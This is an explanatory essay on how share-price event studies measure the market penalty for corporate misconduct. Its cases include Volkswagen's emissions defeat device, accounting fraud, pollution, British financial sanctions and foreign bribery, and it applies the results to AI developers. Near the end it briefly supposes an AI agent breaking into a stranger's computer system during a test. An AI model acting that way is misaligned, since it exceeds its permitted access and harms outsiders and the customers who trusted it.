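### What can go wrong

If insiders sell before the announcement, part of the loss comes before day 0, and a window that starts on day 0 leaves it out. Starting the window earlier includes that loss, but each extra day adds random price movements, which make the total harder to tell from noise.

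Bad news often comes out in stages, and investors react to each stage only to the extent that it surprises them. If they already expect a $3 billion fine, the share price may not move on the day the court imposes it. An event study of that day would show no market penalty, even though the company's market value fell by $3 billion months earlier.

Subtracting the market's return removes the effect of market-wide news, but not of other news about the same company, such as a profit warning issued that afternoon. The estimate of the share's normal return can also be wrong, especially if the share price has just soared. With an α of 0.1% a day, the method counts a month in which neither the share nor the market moved as a loss of about 2%.

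A single company provides only one observation, so researchers often average the CARs of many companies that suffered similar events. If the events are independent, chance movements in individual shares tend to cancel out. But the ordinary test measures s in quieter times, so if the news itself makes shares more volatile, chance movements look significant. This also happens if the companies' abnormal returns tend to move together, because fifty such companies provide less information than fifty independent ones.

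#### The cyber-incident correction

Maréchal and colleagues show how much these last two errors can matter. They measured abnormal returns over the three days centred on each of 167 cyber incidents at 73 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Their model of normal returns also allowed for the fact that shares in small companies, and shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets, tend to move differently from the market.

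For the 126 incidents with complete price records, the average loss was about 0.8% of the company's value, close to what earlier researchers had found. The loss was significant at the 5% level using the ordinary t-statistic (−2.4), but not after correcting for shared price movements (−1.8) or for both those movements and the extra volatility (−1.0).

The correction for shared movements divides t by √(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. In this study r was only 0.012, but with 48 companies the correction still reduces t by a fifth.

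The correction leaves the estimated loss at 0.8% but makes it less certain. Earlier papers that reported a reliable market-wide penalty for cyber incidents probably claimed too much, though the work by Maréchal and colleagues is itself still a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed.

They also claim that data breaches are an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. They tested eleven types of incident, so about one would pass their loosest test, at the 10% level, by chance. The median loss from a data breach was only $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the average. Their estimate of a 5.2% loss for health companies is not significant (t = −1.6).

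The result also depended on the time window. The average loss over three days disappeared over eleven, because the companies' shares had been rising before the incidents. A claim that "the market punished" a company is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which days it covers.

### Volkswagen's loss

It is clear without any statistical correction that investors punished Volkswagen in September 2015, but it is harder to work out what they were punishing it for.

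Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and use their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused the company on Friday 18 September. Volkswagen admitted the deception on Sunday, and on Tuesday it disclosed that about eleven million cars worldwide contained the software, known as a defeat device. It set aside €6.5 billion that day to deal with the scandal. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned on Wednesday.

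Day 0 was Monday 21 September, the first trading day after the admission. Volkswagen had voting ordinary shares and non-voting preference shares. Their cumulative abnormal returns, measured against a model with five market factors, were as follows.

| From 21 September to | Ordinary shares | Preference shares |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | −17.2% | −18.9% |
| 22 September | −28.7% | −33.8% |
| 28 September | −34.8% | −42.7% |
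| 5 October | −42.6% | −52.2% |
| 12 October | −17.0% | −36.9% |

All of these losses are highly significant. In the fifteen trading days before the admission, the abnormal return was about −2.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There is therefore no sign that the news had leaked to investors, although Volkswagen had confessed privately to regulators on 3 September.

Between 21 and 28 September, the two kinds of share together lost €27.4 billion of market value before adjusting for the market's movement. The abnormal loss, which makes that adjustment, was almost the same at €25.9 billion because Volkswagen's shares fell far more than the market moved. Early unadjusted figures vary with the dates used and where the shares traded. *The impact of Volkswagen on the automobile stock market*, a post the think tank Bruegel published soon after the news, gives a fall of 28.64%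 since 17 September. Certificates representing Volkswagen shares in the United States fell 33% in two trading days.

The raw and abnormal figures can have opposite signs for companies that the news affected less. Toyota lost €1.9 billion of market value over the same days, but its abnormal return was a gain of €2.1 billion because the market fell further than Toyota did.

#### How much of it was reputation

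Volkswagen set aside €6.5 billion, equal to 8.45% of its market value. If this was the direct cost of the scandal and the rest of the fall in market value was reputational loss, then the reputational loss was up to five times the direct cost. This is the most quoted result of the case, but it depends heavily on those assumptions.

The figure of five comes from the preference shares on 5 October, when they had lost 52.2%. A week later, the ordinary shares had recovered enough that their reputational loss was about equal to the direct cost and no longer statistically significant. A researcher could accurately report either result, because they measure different shares on different dates.

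The €6.5 billion is an even bigger problem because it was the company's own first guess, made two days after it confessed. Newspapers were already writing about American fines of up to $18 billion, and Volkswagen later set aside more than $18 billion for 2015 alone. If investors expected the company to pay $18 billion, about €16 billion at the exchange rate of the time, the reputational part of the €25.9 billion abnormal loss falls from €19.4 billion to about €10 billion. By 2019, the company put the total cost at €30 billion. Investors who had foreseen that cost would have had good reason to mark the shares down by the full €25.9 billion even if they thought Volkswagen would lose no customers.

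The market penalty was huge, but nobody can say with confidence that most of it was reputational. Part of the fall in Volkswagen's share price may also have been panic, though Bachmann and colleagues, who studied the scandal's effect on other German carmakers, report that the shares were still 24% below their pre-scandal price at the end of August 2016. By then, a year of unrelated news had also affected the price.

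Bondholders also lost money. The Volkswagen bonds in the sample had an abnormal return of −7.6% by 5 October, which means that lenders wanted a higher return for holding the company's debt. If the rest of Volkswagen's debt fell by the same proportion, the total loss would have been about €18 billion. But the sampled bonds were only 7% of that debt, so this estimate is little more than a guess.

#### Ten announcements

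*The contagion effect of environmental violations* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2020) splits the scandal into ten events and runs an event study on each. Only the first harmed Volkswagen's shares. The later events had significant effects only on other companies in the German car industry.

The later penalties still cost Volkswagen money. Investors had probably priced in much of what was coming, so they learned less about Volkswagen than about its rivals when the penalties came. The finding matters for anyone hoping that the market will add to a fine. If the shares fall when the misconduct comes to light and do not move when the court rules, the regulator adds to the market penalty mainly by exposing the offence.

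### What it cost other companies

European carmakers other than Volkswagen had an average abnormal return of −12.9% by 28 September, while carmakers elsewhere had no significant loss. Bruegel, using raw prices over a slightly different period, had concluded that German manufacturers were hit no harder than others, with Ford down 12.4% and BMW down only 3.9%.

Volkswagen's competitors had combined abnormal losses of €18.3 billion by 28 September, including €8.1 billion at Daimler, which makes Mercedes-Benz cars, and €4.5 billion at BMW. The European carmakers' shares had recovered by 12 October, but their bonds had not fully recovered.

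In *Shareholder Value Effects of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal on the Automotive Ecosystem*, Jacobs and Singhal (2020) traced the losses along the supply chain. In the week after the news, Volkswagen's direct suppliers lost 2.7% on average, and its European suppliers lost 5.5%. Suppliers that depended most on Volkswagen, or made parts for engines and emissions systems, did worse. Volkswagen's European business customers lost 5.3%, while parts makers that did not supply Volkswagen gained.

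Estimates for American companies conflict. *Caught red-handed* ran separate event studies on 33 companies in the American car industry and estimated their combined losses at about $6.44 billion. The five-factor study that produced the European figures found no significant loss among American carmakers. The 33 companies included suppliers, which may explain part of the difference, and a sum of many small estimates can also contain a lot of noise.

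Customers reacted as well. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2017), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, compared American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars with sales of non-German makes before and after the scandal. They then built a model of how buyers choose cars, and used it to simulate what would have happened if buyers' opinion of German cars had not changed. The results differ between versions of the paper:

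| Version | Estimate for the other German carmakers in the United States |
|---|---|
| Working paper, revised July 2019 | Net loss of 104,661 cars worth $5.2 billion in 2016 |
| Same version | Loss of 472,084 cars worth $26.5 billion from damage to the German reputation alone |
| Journal article, 2023 | Drop of $2,057 in what buyers would pay per car, and 34.6% lower annual sales, from the spillover |

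The net loss is much smaller than the reputational loss because many buyers who abandoned Volkswagen switched to another German make. A shift away from diesel cars added a little to the loss. The net estimate is also more credible because it depends less on how well the model separates two large, opposing effects.

There is fairly good evidence that buyers were reacting to the cars being German, and not just to diesel. Sales of the other German makes fell relative to their competitors even when Bachmann and colleagues left out diesel cars. Opinions of those makes on Twitter worsened, but people did not search for them more often, which they might have done if they had suspected them of the same fraud. The 2023 version of their paper keeps the central finding of a spillover.

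Spillovers complicate deterrence because a carmaker that loses sales over a rival's fraud has a reason to want the whole industry policed, but its own honesty has protected it less than it hoped. If customers respond to one developer's harmful release by trusting every AI model less, careful developers will bear part of the penalty too.

### What Volkswagen paid, and what it changed

Volkswagen admitted the defeat device only after the EPA and its Californian counterpart threatened not to certify its 2016 diesel models for sale. The threat of a fine had not made it confess. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions in May 2014, and for more than a year the company gave regulators technical excuses. It also recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that barely helped.

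Volkswagen's payments came later. A civil settlement in July 2016 cost about $15 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners. In early 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three American felony charges (Auburn University's Center for Ethical Organizational Cultures, *Volkswagen Cleans Up Reputation After Emissions Scandal*) and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. In 2018 it accepted a German penalty of €1 billion. Only €5 million of that was a fine, the legal maximum. Prosecutors set the other €995 million to take away what the company had gained.

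These sums allow a rough check of the condition in the previous section. If Volkswagen gained about €1 billion and the scandal cost it €30 billion, the fraud made financial sense only if the chance of paying was below about 3%. An eight-year delay before paying, discounted at 10% a year, raises that threshold to about 7%. The prosecutors' €1 billion figure may understate the gain, but even if the gain was several times larger, Volkswagen would have needed to be very confident of escaping.

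Volkswagen's managers could not have known that the bill would be €30 billion, because all earlier American cases of emissions cheating together had produced about $1.1 billion in penalties. The 2016 penalty is therefore a poor measure of the threat the company faced when it designed the software. It is also possible that nobody estimated the likely penalty, or that the engineers who chose to cheat were thinking about their own jobs.

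Courts punished some individuals. American judges sent the engineer James Liang to prison for 40 months and the manager Oliver Schmidt for seven years. American prosecutors charged Winterkorn with fraud in 2018, but he stayed in Germany, where his trial opened in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, confessed and received a suspended sentence in 2023. In May 2025, a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

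As part of its US plea, Volkswagen accepted an independent monitor, the former US deputy attorney general Larry Thompson. During his three-year term, the company rewrote its code of conduct, expanded its whistleblower system and tightened its controls on product development. Thompson certified the new compliance programme in 2020. His certification is evidence that the company adopted the required procedures, but only indirect evidence that its engineers behave differently. Volkswagen also stopped selling diesel passenger cars in the United States, so it could no longer repeat the original offence there.

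Volkswagen's conduct in Europe gives more reason for doubt. The software update it installed to repair its older diesels reduced their pollution controls whenever the outside temperature was below 15°C or above 33°C. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this, too, was a defeat device, which the law could allow only in narrow circumstances. The German regulator had approved the update, so the case is not a simple repeat of the fraud. But a company determined to keep well within the law would probably not have chosen this repair.

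Customers did not abandon Volkswagen worldwide either. Auburn University's Center for Ethical Organizational Cultures reports that the company later set a record for deliveries, nearly 40% of them in China.

### Did other carmakers take notice?

Most major carmakers turned out to have had some problem with emissions rules. Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay about $800 million in 2019 over diesel vehicles from model years 2014 to 2016, and Mitsubishi admitted using improper fuel-economy tests for 25 years. These cases mostly concern vehicles designed before September 2015, so they cannot show whether Volkswagen's punishment deterred anyone.

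Evidence about later vehicles is more useful, and some of it is discouraging. In December 2023 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion. The US government alleged that it had put defeat devices in about 630,000 pickup-truck engines from model years 2013 to 2019, including several model years after the Volkswagen scandal. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing. Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a scheme to submit false engine-test data from 2010 to 2019. Both companies had seen Volkswagen penalized, but a company already cheating may have thought it dangerous to stop, because an abrupt change in an engine's performance can attract regulators' attention and Volkswagen's penalties had shown how expensive confessing could be.

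New diesel cars in Europe became much cleaner on the road in the late 2010s, but this is not clear evidence of general deterrence, because the emissions test also changed. From September 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a test on real roads, where a car cannot easily recognise that it is being tested. EU governments had approved the first part of that test in May 2015, four months before the scandal, and it would have cleaned up many of these cars even if Volkswagen had never paid anything. The scandal may still have made the final rules stricter, and fear of a similar bill may have made carmakers more careful.

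## Separating the fine from lost business, and why the victim matters

Economists estimate a company's reputational loss by subtraction:

reputational loss = market penalty − expected legal penalties − correction of false accounts

Nobody observes this remainder directly, so a mistake in any of the other three figures carries over into it. In the Volkswagen case, raising the assumed legal bill from €6.5 billion to about €16 billion cut the estimated reputational loss almost in half.

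*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) illustrates the correction with an example. A company without debt has $100 of assets, and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets, or $150. Its managers then falsely report another $10 of assets. Investors apply the same multiple to $110 and value the company at $165. When the truth comes out, the shares lose $15 of value even if no regulator fines the company and no customer leaves.

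Suppose the company's value actually falls to $105, and investors expect it to pay $5 in fines and settlements. Of the $60 fall, $15 comes from correcting the accounts and $5 from the expected fines and settlements. The remaining $40 is the reputational loss.

### Accounting fraud

The proportions in that example are close to what Karpoff and colleagues found in real frauds. They collected all 585 cases of false accounting that American federal authorities brought against companies between 1978 and 2002. The average case lasted more than four years, and the news came out in stages, such as an admission by the company, an investigation, charges and a settlement. They added up the abnormal returns only on days with news. For the 384 companies with usable share prices and accounts, the sum averaged −38%.

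They measured the legal penalties by the fines and settlements that companies eventually paid. They estimated the correction by multiplying each company's largest yearly write-off during the case by the typical ratio of market value to assets in its industry.

| Part of the loss | Total for 384 companies | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of false accounts | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
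| Settlements with investors | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Reputational loss | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |
| All | $152.5 billion | 100% |

The paper gives the combined share of fines and settlements as 8.8%, although its dollar figures come to 8.9%.

The percentages are shares of the total dollars lost, so they cannot be used to break down the 38% average fall. A few very large companies dominate that total. The mean loss was $397 million, while the median was $21 million. The median company paid no fine or settlement, and when the researchers used medians, reputational loss was 92% of the overall loss.

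The correction is the least certain part of the calculation. Many write-offs have nothing to do with fraud, which makes the estimate too high. But a company that faked rapid growth may have traded at far more than its industry's usual multiple, which would make the estimate too low. For the reputational loss to disappear, the true correction would have to be 3.7 times the estimate. That is possible for some companies but hard to believe for the group as a whole.

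"Reputational loss" is also a slightly misleading name, because in this study it includes the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls, as well as lost customers and more expensive loans. About half of the 384 companies collapsed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, but the loss doesn't come mainly from companies that were already failing. The reputational share was higher among those that survived, at 73%.

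### Pollution

Companies that pollute do not seem to suffer this extra loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the companies' market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties.

According to asset manager Mirova's summary, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the study covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares had an average two-day abnormal return of −1.69% when a newspaper first reported an allegation and −1.58% when it first reported formal charges. Where the researchers knew the penalty, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and clean-up or compliance cost an average of $93.6 million.

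These legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, while the average fall in value was 0.62%. That comparison includes cases that newspapers first reported when the company settled, and investors may already have known about those violations by then. Without those cases, about a fifth of the fall was left over as reputational loss, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero.

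*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier working paper on 283 cases, shows that the market reaction depended heavily on when the first report came. Share prices fell by 1.6% on allegations and 1.9% on charges, but hardly moved when the first report was of a settlement. For the 35 allegations and charges with a known final penalty, the penalty averaged 1.70% of the company's value, compared with a 1.55% fall in share price.

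Some of what these studies count as a legal penalty is money the company should have spent earlier. In 1981 the electricity company Ohio Edison paid a $1.55 million fine for emissions from its power plants and agreed to spend an estimated $367 million to comply with the Clean Air Act. The $367 million is only loosely a penalty, because the company had saved money by not complying sooner. But a fall in the company's value caused by that spending is still not evidence that it lost customers.

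Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis and confirmed its results, then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less, and there was still no significant reputational loss on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Brady (2018) suggested that shares fell less because investors were paying more attention to companies' environmental records, so new violations surprised them less. A simpler explanation is that the penalties had come to matter less to the companies. If investors react mainly to the expected fine, a fine that is small relative to the company will barely move its shares.

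Other event studies report that investors punish irresponsible companies. Flammer's *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (2013) found significant falls in share prices after news of environmentally irresponsible behaviour at American companies between 1980 and 2009. Krüger's *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (2012) found strongly negative reactions to bad news about companies' social responsibility. Both results are consistent with the pollution studies, which also found that share prices fell. They would conflict only if the falls were larger than the legal penalties investors expected.

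### Two kinds of victim under one regulator

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who suffers, including which agencies punish them and which industries the companies are in. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a closer comparison using British financial penalties, most of them imposed by the same regulator.

The Financial Services Authority, which regulated British finance at the time, normally announced nothing until it had finished a case and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare in Britain, so investors did not have to guess what a court might add later.

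Armour and colleagues began with 341 announcements by the regulator and the London Stock Exchange from 2001 to 2011. They kept 40 after dropping cases against individuals and unlisted companies, cases where the news had leaked, cases without an exact compensation figure, and cases where other news about the company came out at the same time.

In 26 of these, the company had harmed its own customers or investors. For example, Abbey Life, a subsidiary of the bank Lloyds, paid a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation for selling people unsuitable mortgage investments. In the other 14, the company had harmed people who did not deal with it. In one of these, the Royal Bank of Scotland paid £750,000 for breaking rules against money laundering.

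| Average, as a share of company value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

Regulators fined companies more heavily for harming third parties, yet those companies' shares did not fall. The shares rose 0.43%, but the gain is not statistically significant, and there is no reason to think investors approve of misconduct such as money laundering.

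The study's best-known result is that reputational losses are nearly nine times the size of fines. That figure covers all 40 cases and excludes compensation. Where the victims were customers or investors, the table implies a reputational loss about 18 times the fine, or seven and a half times the fine and compensation combined.

The study has only 14 third-party cases, too few to rule out a modest reputational loss, such as a true average of about 1.5%. The difference between the two groups is still statistically significant, and its direction did not change when Armour and colleagues put back 40 of the 43 listed-company cases they had dropped. In the largest sample, of 80 cases, the average fall after harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.3%, which was significant on a rank-based test but not on the ordinary t-test.

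The reputational loss also had no clear relation to the size of the payment. A small fine may therefore trigger a large market penalty, provided the news gives customers or investors a reason to worry.

### Why customers leave

People who deal with a company rely on promises they cannot easily check. A bank's customers assume it sells them suitable products, and its lenders assume it reports its accounts honestly. If the company breaks such a promise to one customer, the others have reason to fear the same treatment. They may leave, pay less or demand guarantees. Lenders may want more interest, and suppliers may ask for cash in advance. These changes reduce future profits, and the share price falls as soon as investors expect them.

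When a company harms third parties, meaning people who do not buy from, lend to, invest in or work for it, its trading partners have no such reason to change their terms. In their 1999 paper, Karpoff and colleagues imagine an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The people who fish downstream suffer, but they buy nothing from the company and so cannot take their business elsewhere. Its customers get the same plated metal as before.

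Some customers do care about strangers, and may join a boycott. A town may refuse to let a known polluter build its next incinerator, and a buyer may suspect that a company that falsifies its pollution records also falsifies its product tests. These reactions would all show up as reputational loss, but the pollution studies suggest they are usually too weak or too rare to cost the average company much.

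The fraud data give the theory some further support. Reputational loss made up a larger share of the total loss at companies that did research and development, and at companies with many intangible assets, whose promises are presumably harder for outsiders to check. Both results narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level. The reputational share was also higher at companies with more debt, which suggests that lenders were among those who changed their terms.

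#### Volkswagen's two groups of victims

The same Volkswagen software harmed both buyers, who had paid for cars that were supposed to be clean, and bystanders, who breathed the exhaust. If the theory is right, Volkswagen should have suffered a large reputational loss for harming buyers and little loss for harming bystanders.

Volkswagen's enormous loss of market value fits that prediction but does not confirm it, because a large enough legal bill could explain the whole loss. The legal bill also depended heavily on the deceived buyers, who received most of the American civil settlement. Without them, Volkswagen would probably have paid much less in court and lost much less market value.

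Car sales are somewhat more informative than the share price. American buyers also turned away from other German makes, including their petrol cars. Since BMW's petrol cars were not to blame for the exhaust emissions, this looks more like doubt about German carmakers' products than anger about the emissions. But some buyers may simply have come to dislike German carmakers.

The 1999 pollution study includes 35 cases in which a company recalled a product to avoid environmental sanctions, as American Motors did with 62,000 cars in 1984. Share prices fell more in these cases than in the others. The theory would predict this because a recall affects buyers directly, but Karpoff and colleagues attributed the larger falls to the cost of the recalls.

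### What else ends up in the remainder

A company that profited from cheating loses those profits when it has to stop, even if every customer forgives it. Volkswagen, for instance, gave up selling diesel passenger cars in the United States. Subtracting the fine from the company's market loss leaves these lost profits in the estimate of reputational loss, although they come from losing an unfair advantage.

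Armour and colleagues tested whether lost profits explained the falls in value, using the 26 cases in which customers or investors were the victims. They compared misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as selling unsuitable products, with misconduct that did not, such as telling investors important news too late. If lost profits were the explanation, the falls should have been larger after the profitable misconduct. They found no such difference, though with only 26 cases they could easily have missed a moderate one.

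The subtraction also counts unreported legal fees as lost reputation, though these would have to be very large to matter in the fraud study. Karpoff and colleagues calculated that even if companies spent as much on their defence as on fines and settlements, reputational loss would still be more than half of the total.

The method also uses the penalties companies eventually paid as a stand-in for what investors expected at the time. Across many companies, overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel out, unless investors tend to make the same kind of error. For such errors to explain the whole reputational loss from fraud, investors would have had to expect legal penalties about eight and a half times as large as the real ones, year after year, which is very unlikely.

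The pollution result is more sensitive to such errors because the amounts are small. In the 35 early cases, companies lost 1.55% of their value and paid penalties equal to 1.70% of it. If investors had expected penalties of only 1%, the remaining 0.55 percentage points of the loss would have been reputational. Published claims are no better a guide to what investors expected. When the 1999 study added cases with only a threatened or projected penalty, such as a $1.8 billion lawsuit against the Charter Company over dioxin poisoning, the average legal cost rose to 37% of company value, but shares fell by only 2.1%. Investors evidently did not expect companies to pay such sums in full.

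Case selection affects the studies in different ways. The pollution cases came from one newspaper, which probably printed the more serious or shocking ones. Those cases should have angered customers most, which makes the near-zero reputational loss more striking. The fraud cases were those federal authorities thought worth pursuing, and milder dishonesty may cost a company much less. A large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith, which Armour and colleagues cite, found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

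Lost profits, legal fees and the choice of serious cases all tend to make reputational loss look larger than it is. This is a good reason to distrust the exact multiples for fraud and mis-selling, but it doesn't suggest that the researchers missed a large loss among polluters. Mirova points out that the 2005 sample ends before social media and mainstream sustainable investing, which may have made customers and investors less forgiving. The 2019 replication uses newer data and shows little sign of this so far.

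### A prediction for AI developers

If AI follows the same pattern, a developer that leaks its customers' data or sells them an unreliable model should lose considerably more market value than it expects to pay in fines and damages. A developer whose model helps criminals defraud people who have never used it should lose only about as much as it expects to pay. If the law provides no penalty, or victims cannot prove which model was involved, that developer would lose almost no market value.

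Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and an incident will cost it $1 billion in legal penalties. Its market value should fall by about $1 billion if the victims are strangers, and by another $11.5 billion if they are customers and the British average applies. The extra loss would probably be smaller, since Armour and colleagues found some evidence that larger companies lose a smaller percentage of their value. A loss of 2% or 3% is within the normal three-day movement of a volatile share, so testing the prediction would take more than one incident.

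Some harm to outsiders will also alarm customers. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer system during a test, companies that have given the same agent access to their own systems have good reason to worry. The market penalty depends on whether customers learn of a danger to themselves. The prediction is clearest when they do not, such as when someone uses a model to make fake intimate images of a person who has never been a customer.

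Lawmakers would then need to set larger legal penalties for harm to third parties, because it causes smaller market losses for the company responsible. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, left environmental crimes out of its rules for companies, which took effect in 1991. Nearly all the proposals it later considered would have set higher fines for these crimes than for other business crimes. Karpoff and colleagues argued in 1999 that higher fines make sense only if polluting does relatively little damage to a company's reputation, as the results of their study suggested.

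In the earlier example, a release did $4 billion of harm and the developer had an 80% chance of having to pay, so damages had to be $5 billion to make it bear the full expected cost. The court would have to award that full amount if the victims were strangers and no customers left. But if the victims were customers, and the harm was certain to cost the developer $2 billion in lost business, damages of $2.5 billion would be enough.

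## Bribery cases, comparing the gain with the penalty

Bribery cases provide the best measurements of whether misconduct is profitable, because researchers can estimate both the company's gain and its loss. A company usually bribes an official to win a particular contract, permit or tax cut. Investigators estimate the value of that benefit, since American fines depend partly on the offender's gain, and they also trace the bribes. The fines are public, and researchers can use an event study to estimate the fall in the company's value. For Volkswagen, by contrast, almost the only figure for the gain was the €1 billion given by German prosecutors.

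Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 bars companies from bribing foreign officials to win business. The law also covers foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States.

### What the bribes earned and what they cost

*Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017) covers all 143 FCPA actions that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, brought against listed companies between 1978 and May 2013. Share prices were available for 140 of them. The median scheme lasted five years, and more than half of the companies were in the top tenth of listed companies by value.

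They took the value of each contract from the authorities' own estimates and scaled it up by the ratio of the company's market value to its book value. They measured the market penalty as in their fraud study, over about five days of news per case. They then calculated two results:

profit expected when paying the bribe = X − B − pC

profit after detection = X − B − C

Here X is the value of the contract, B the bribe, C the full cost of getting caught and p the chance of getting caught. This is the earlier deterrence condition with the bribe subtracted and no discount for delay. The table gives averages as percentages of a company's market value.

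| | All 140 | Bribery without fraud charges (127) | Accounting fraud charged too (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract (X) | 3.25 | 3.15 | 4.25 |
| Bribe (B) | 0.58 | 0.36 | 2.75 |
| Fines, lawyers and monitors | 3.27 | 2.66 | 9.31 |
| Correction of accounts | 0.78 | 0.52 | 3.30 |
| Reputational loss | 1.01 | −0.81 | 18.79 |
| Full cost of getting caught (C) | 5.06 | 2.37 | 31.40 |
| Expected profit if p is 6.4% | +2.35 | +2.64 | −0.50 |
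| Profit after detection | −2.39 | +0.42 | −29.90 |

For the whole group, the expected profit from bribery is 3.25 − 0.58 − 0.064 × 5.06, or about 2.35% of the company's value. If caught, the average company loses the full 5.06%, for a net loss of 2.39%.

On average, the companies without fraud charges still made a small net gain from bribery after the authorities caught them, so even certain detection would not have deterred them. Their shares fell by 2.6% in total. The direct costs and the correction of their accounts can explain all of that fall, so there is no sign of a reputational loss.

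The other 13 companies lost 33% of their value. In all 13 cases the accounting fraud had almost nothing to do with the bribery, but the same announcements revealed both. The 33% loss fits the earlier evidence about victims, since the fraud deceived the companies' own investors while the bribery mostly harmed foreign taxpayers and rival bidders. The −0.50 in the table leaves out whatever these companies gained from the fraud.

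The average expected profit would have fallen to zero only if the authorities had caught 52.8% of bribing companies, or if the full cost of getting caught had risen 8.3 times. The authorities directly control only the fines and the cost of monitors, which averaged 1.74% of a company's value and would have to reach 38.5% if nothing else changed. Courts seem unlikely to routinely take more than a third of a large company's value over a bribe.

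### How far to trust the calculation

The 6.4% chance of getting caught is the least certain number, because nobody has a list of companies that bribed officials and escaped. Karpoff and colleagues started with 6,857 companies that had foreign sales at some time between 1975 and 2010, including 108 that the authorities had caught. The caught companies tended to be larger, do more research and sell in more countries, especially corrupt ones. The researchers counted a company as a briber if it fitted this profile closely enough for five years in a row. That gave them 1,567 companies, of which the authorities had caught 100, or 6.4%. This is the chance over the whole period, not per year.

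Some of the other 1,467 companies were presumably innocent. If half of them were, the true chance of getting caught was about 12%. The model later flagged 43 of 45 newly charged companies, but this doesn't show that it can tell guilty companies from innocent ones, because a model that flagged every company would have flagged all 45. Bribery still pays on average whether the chance of getting caught is 12% or 40%.

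A more serious problem is that the typical gain was small. The median contract was worth only 0.08% of the company's value, while the median bill for fines, lawyers and monitors was 1.21%. The two medians may belong to different companies, so the difference between them isn't necessarily the typical loss. But they suggest that the typical company lost money once the authorities caught it, and that the average was favorable because of a few very valuable contracts. Even before a company knew whether it would be caught, a 6.4% chance of a 1.21% bill meant an expected bill of about 0.08%, as much as the median contract was worth. Much of the 1.21% is an estimate, because only 48 companies reported what they spent on lawyers and investigators.

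The gains appear larger when measured by share prices. For 62 of the companies, Karpoff and colleagues identified the day investors learned of the contract. The shares rose an average of 3.3% that day, with a median of 2.2%, before investors knew about the bribe. However, contracts that make the news are probably bigger than most.

The formula also counts the whole contract as a gain from the bribe, although an honest bid would sometimes have won. If it would have won half the time, the gain from bribing is half as large, and the companies without fraud charges end up about 1.2% worse off after detection. The expected profit at the time of the bribe is still positive, at 0.7% of value across all 140 companies. So the claim that bribery paid even for companies that got caught depends on how often an honest bid would have won. The evidence that bribery looked profitable in advance, at least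 for the biggest contracts, is much stronger.

The sample leaves out companies that the law deterred. *Making Bribery Profitable Again* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2025) cites substantial evidence that the FCPA reduced bribery, as well as trade and investment in corrupt countries. Managers also have personal reasons to be careful, since 31 people went to prison in the 143 cases, for an average of 15 months.

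#### A penalty ten years later

The formula ignores delay, so it overstates how costly penalties were to companies when they were deciding whether to bribe. Scoular, an American agricultural company, used customs brokers to pay Mexican officials more than $400,000 between 2013 and 2019 to overlook problems with its shipments. McBride reports in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that the company avoided more than $6.5 million in fees and costs. On 17 July 2026, more than six years after the bribery ended, it agreed to pay a penalty of $9,769,521 and to forfeit $414,351, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ And Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026), which does not name the company.

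The total of $10.2 million is well above the net gain of about $6.1 million. But the midpoint of the scheme was in 2016, ten years before the settlement. Discounted at 10% a year, $10.2 million in 2026 was worth $3.9 million in 2016. A company that knew it would pay this penalty would still have profited from the bribes if its discount rate was above about 5%. Legal fees and three years of extra compliance work would reduce that profit and might eliminate it.

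### A tougher law in Britain

Studies of caught companies can't show what bribery is worth to those that are never caught. To address this, the finance researcher Stefan Zeume studied how share prices moved when a government made bribery riskier for everyone. On 25 March 2009 the British government put forward a draft of what became the Bribery Act 2010. Under the draft, companies could face unlimited fines for paying bribes or for lacking controls to prevent them.

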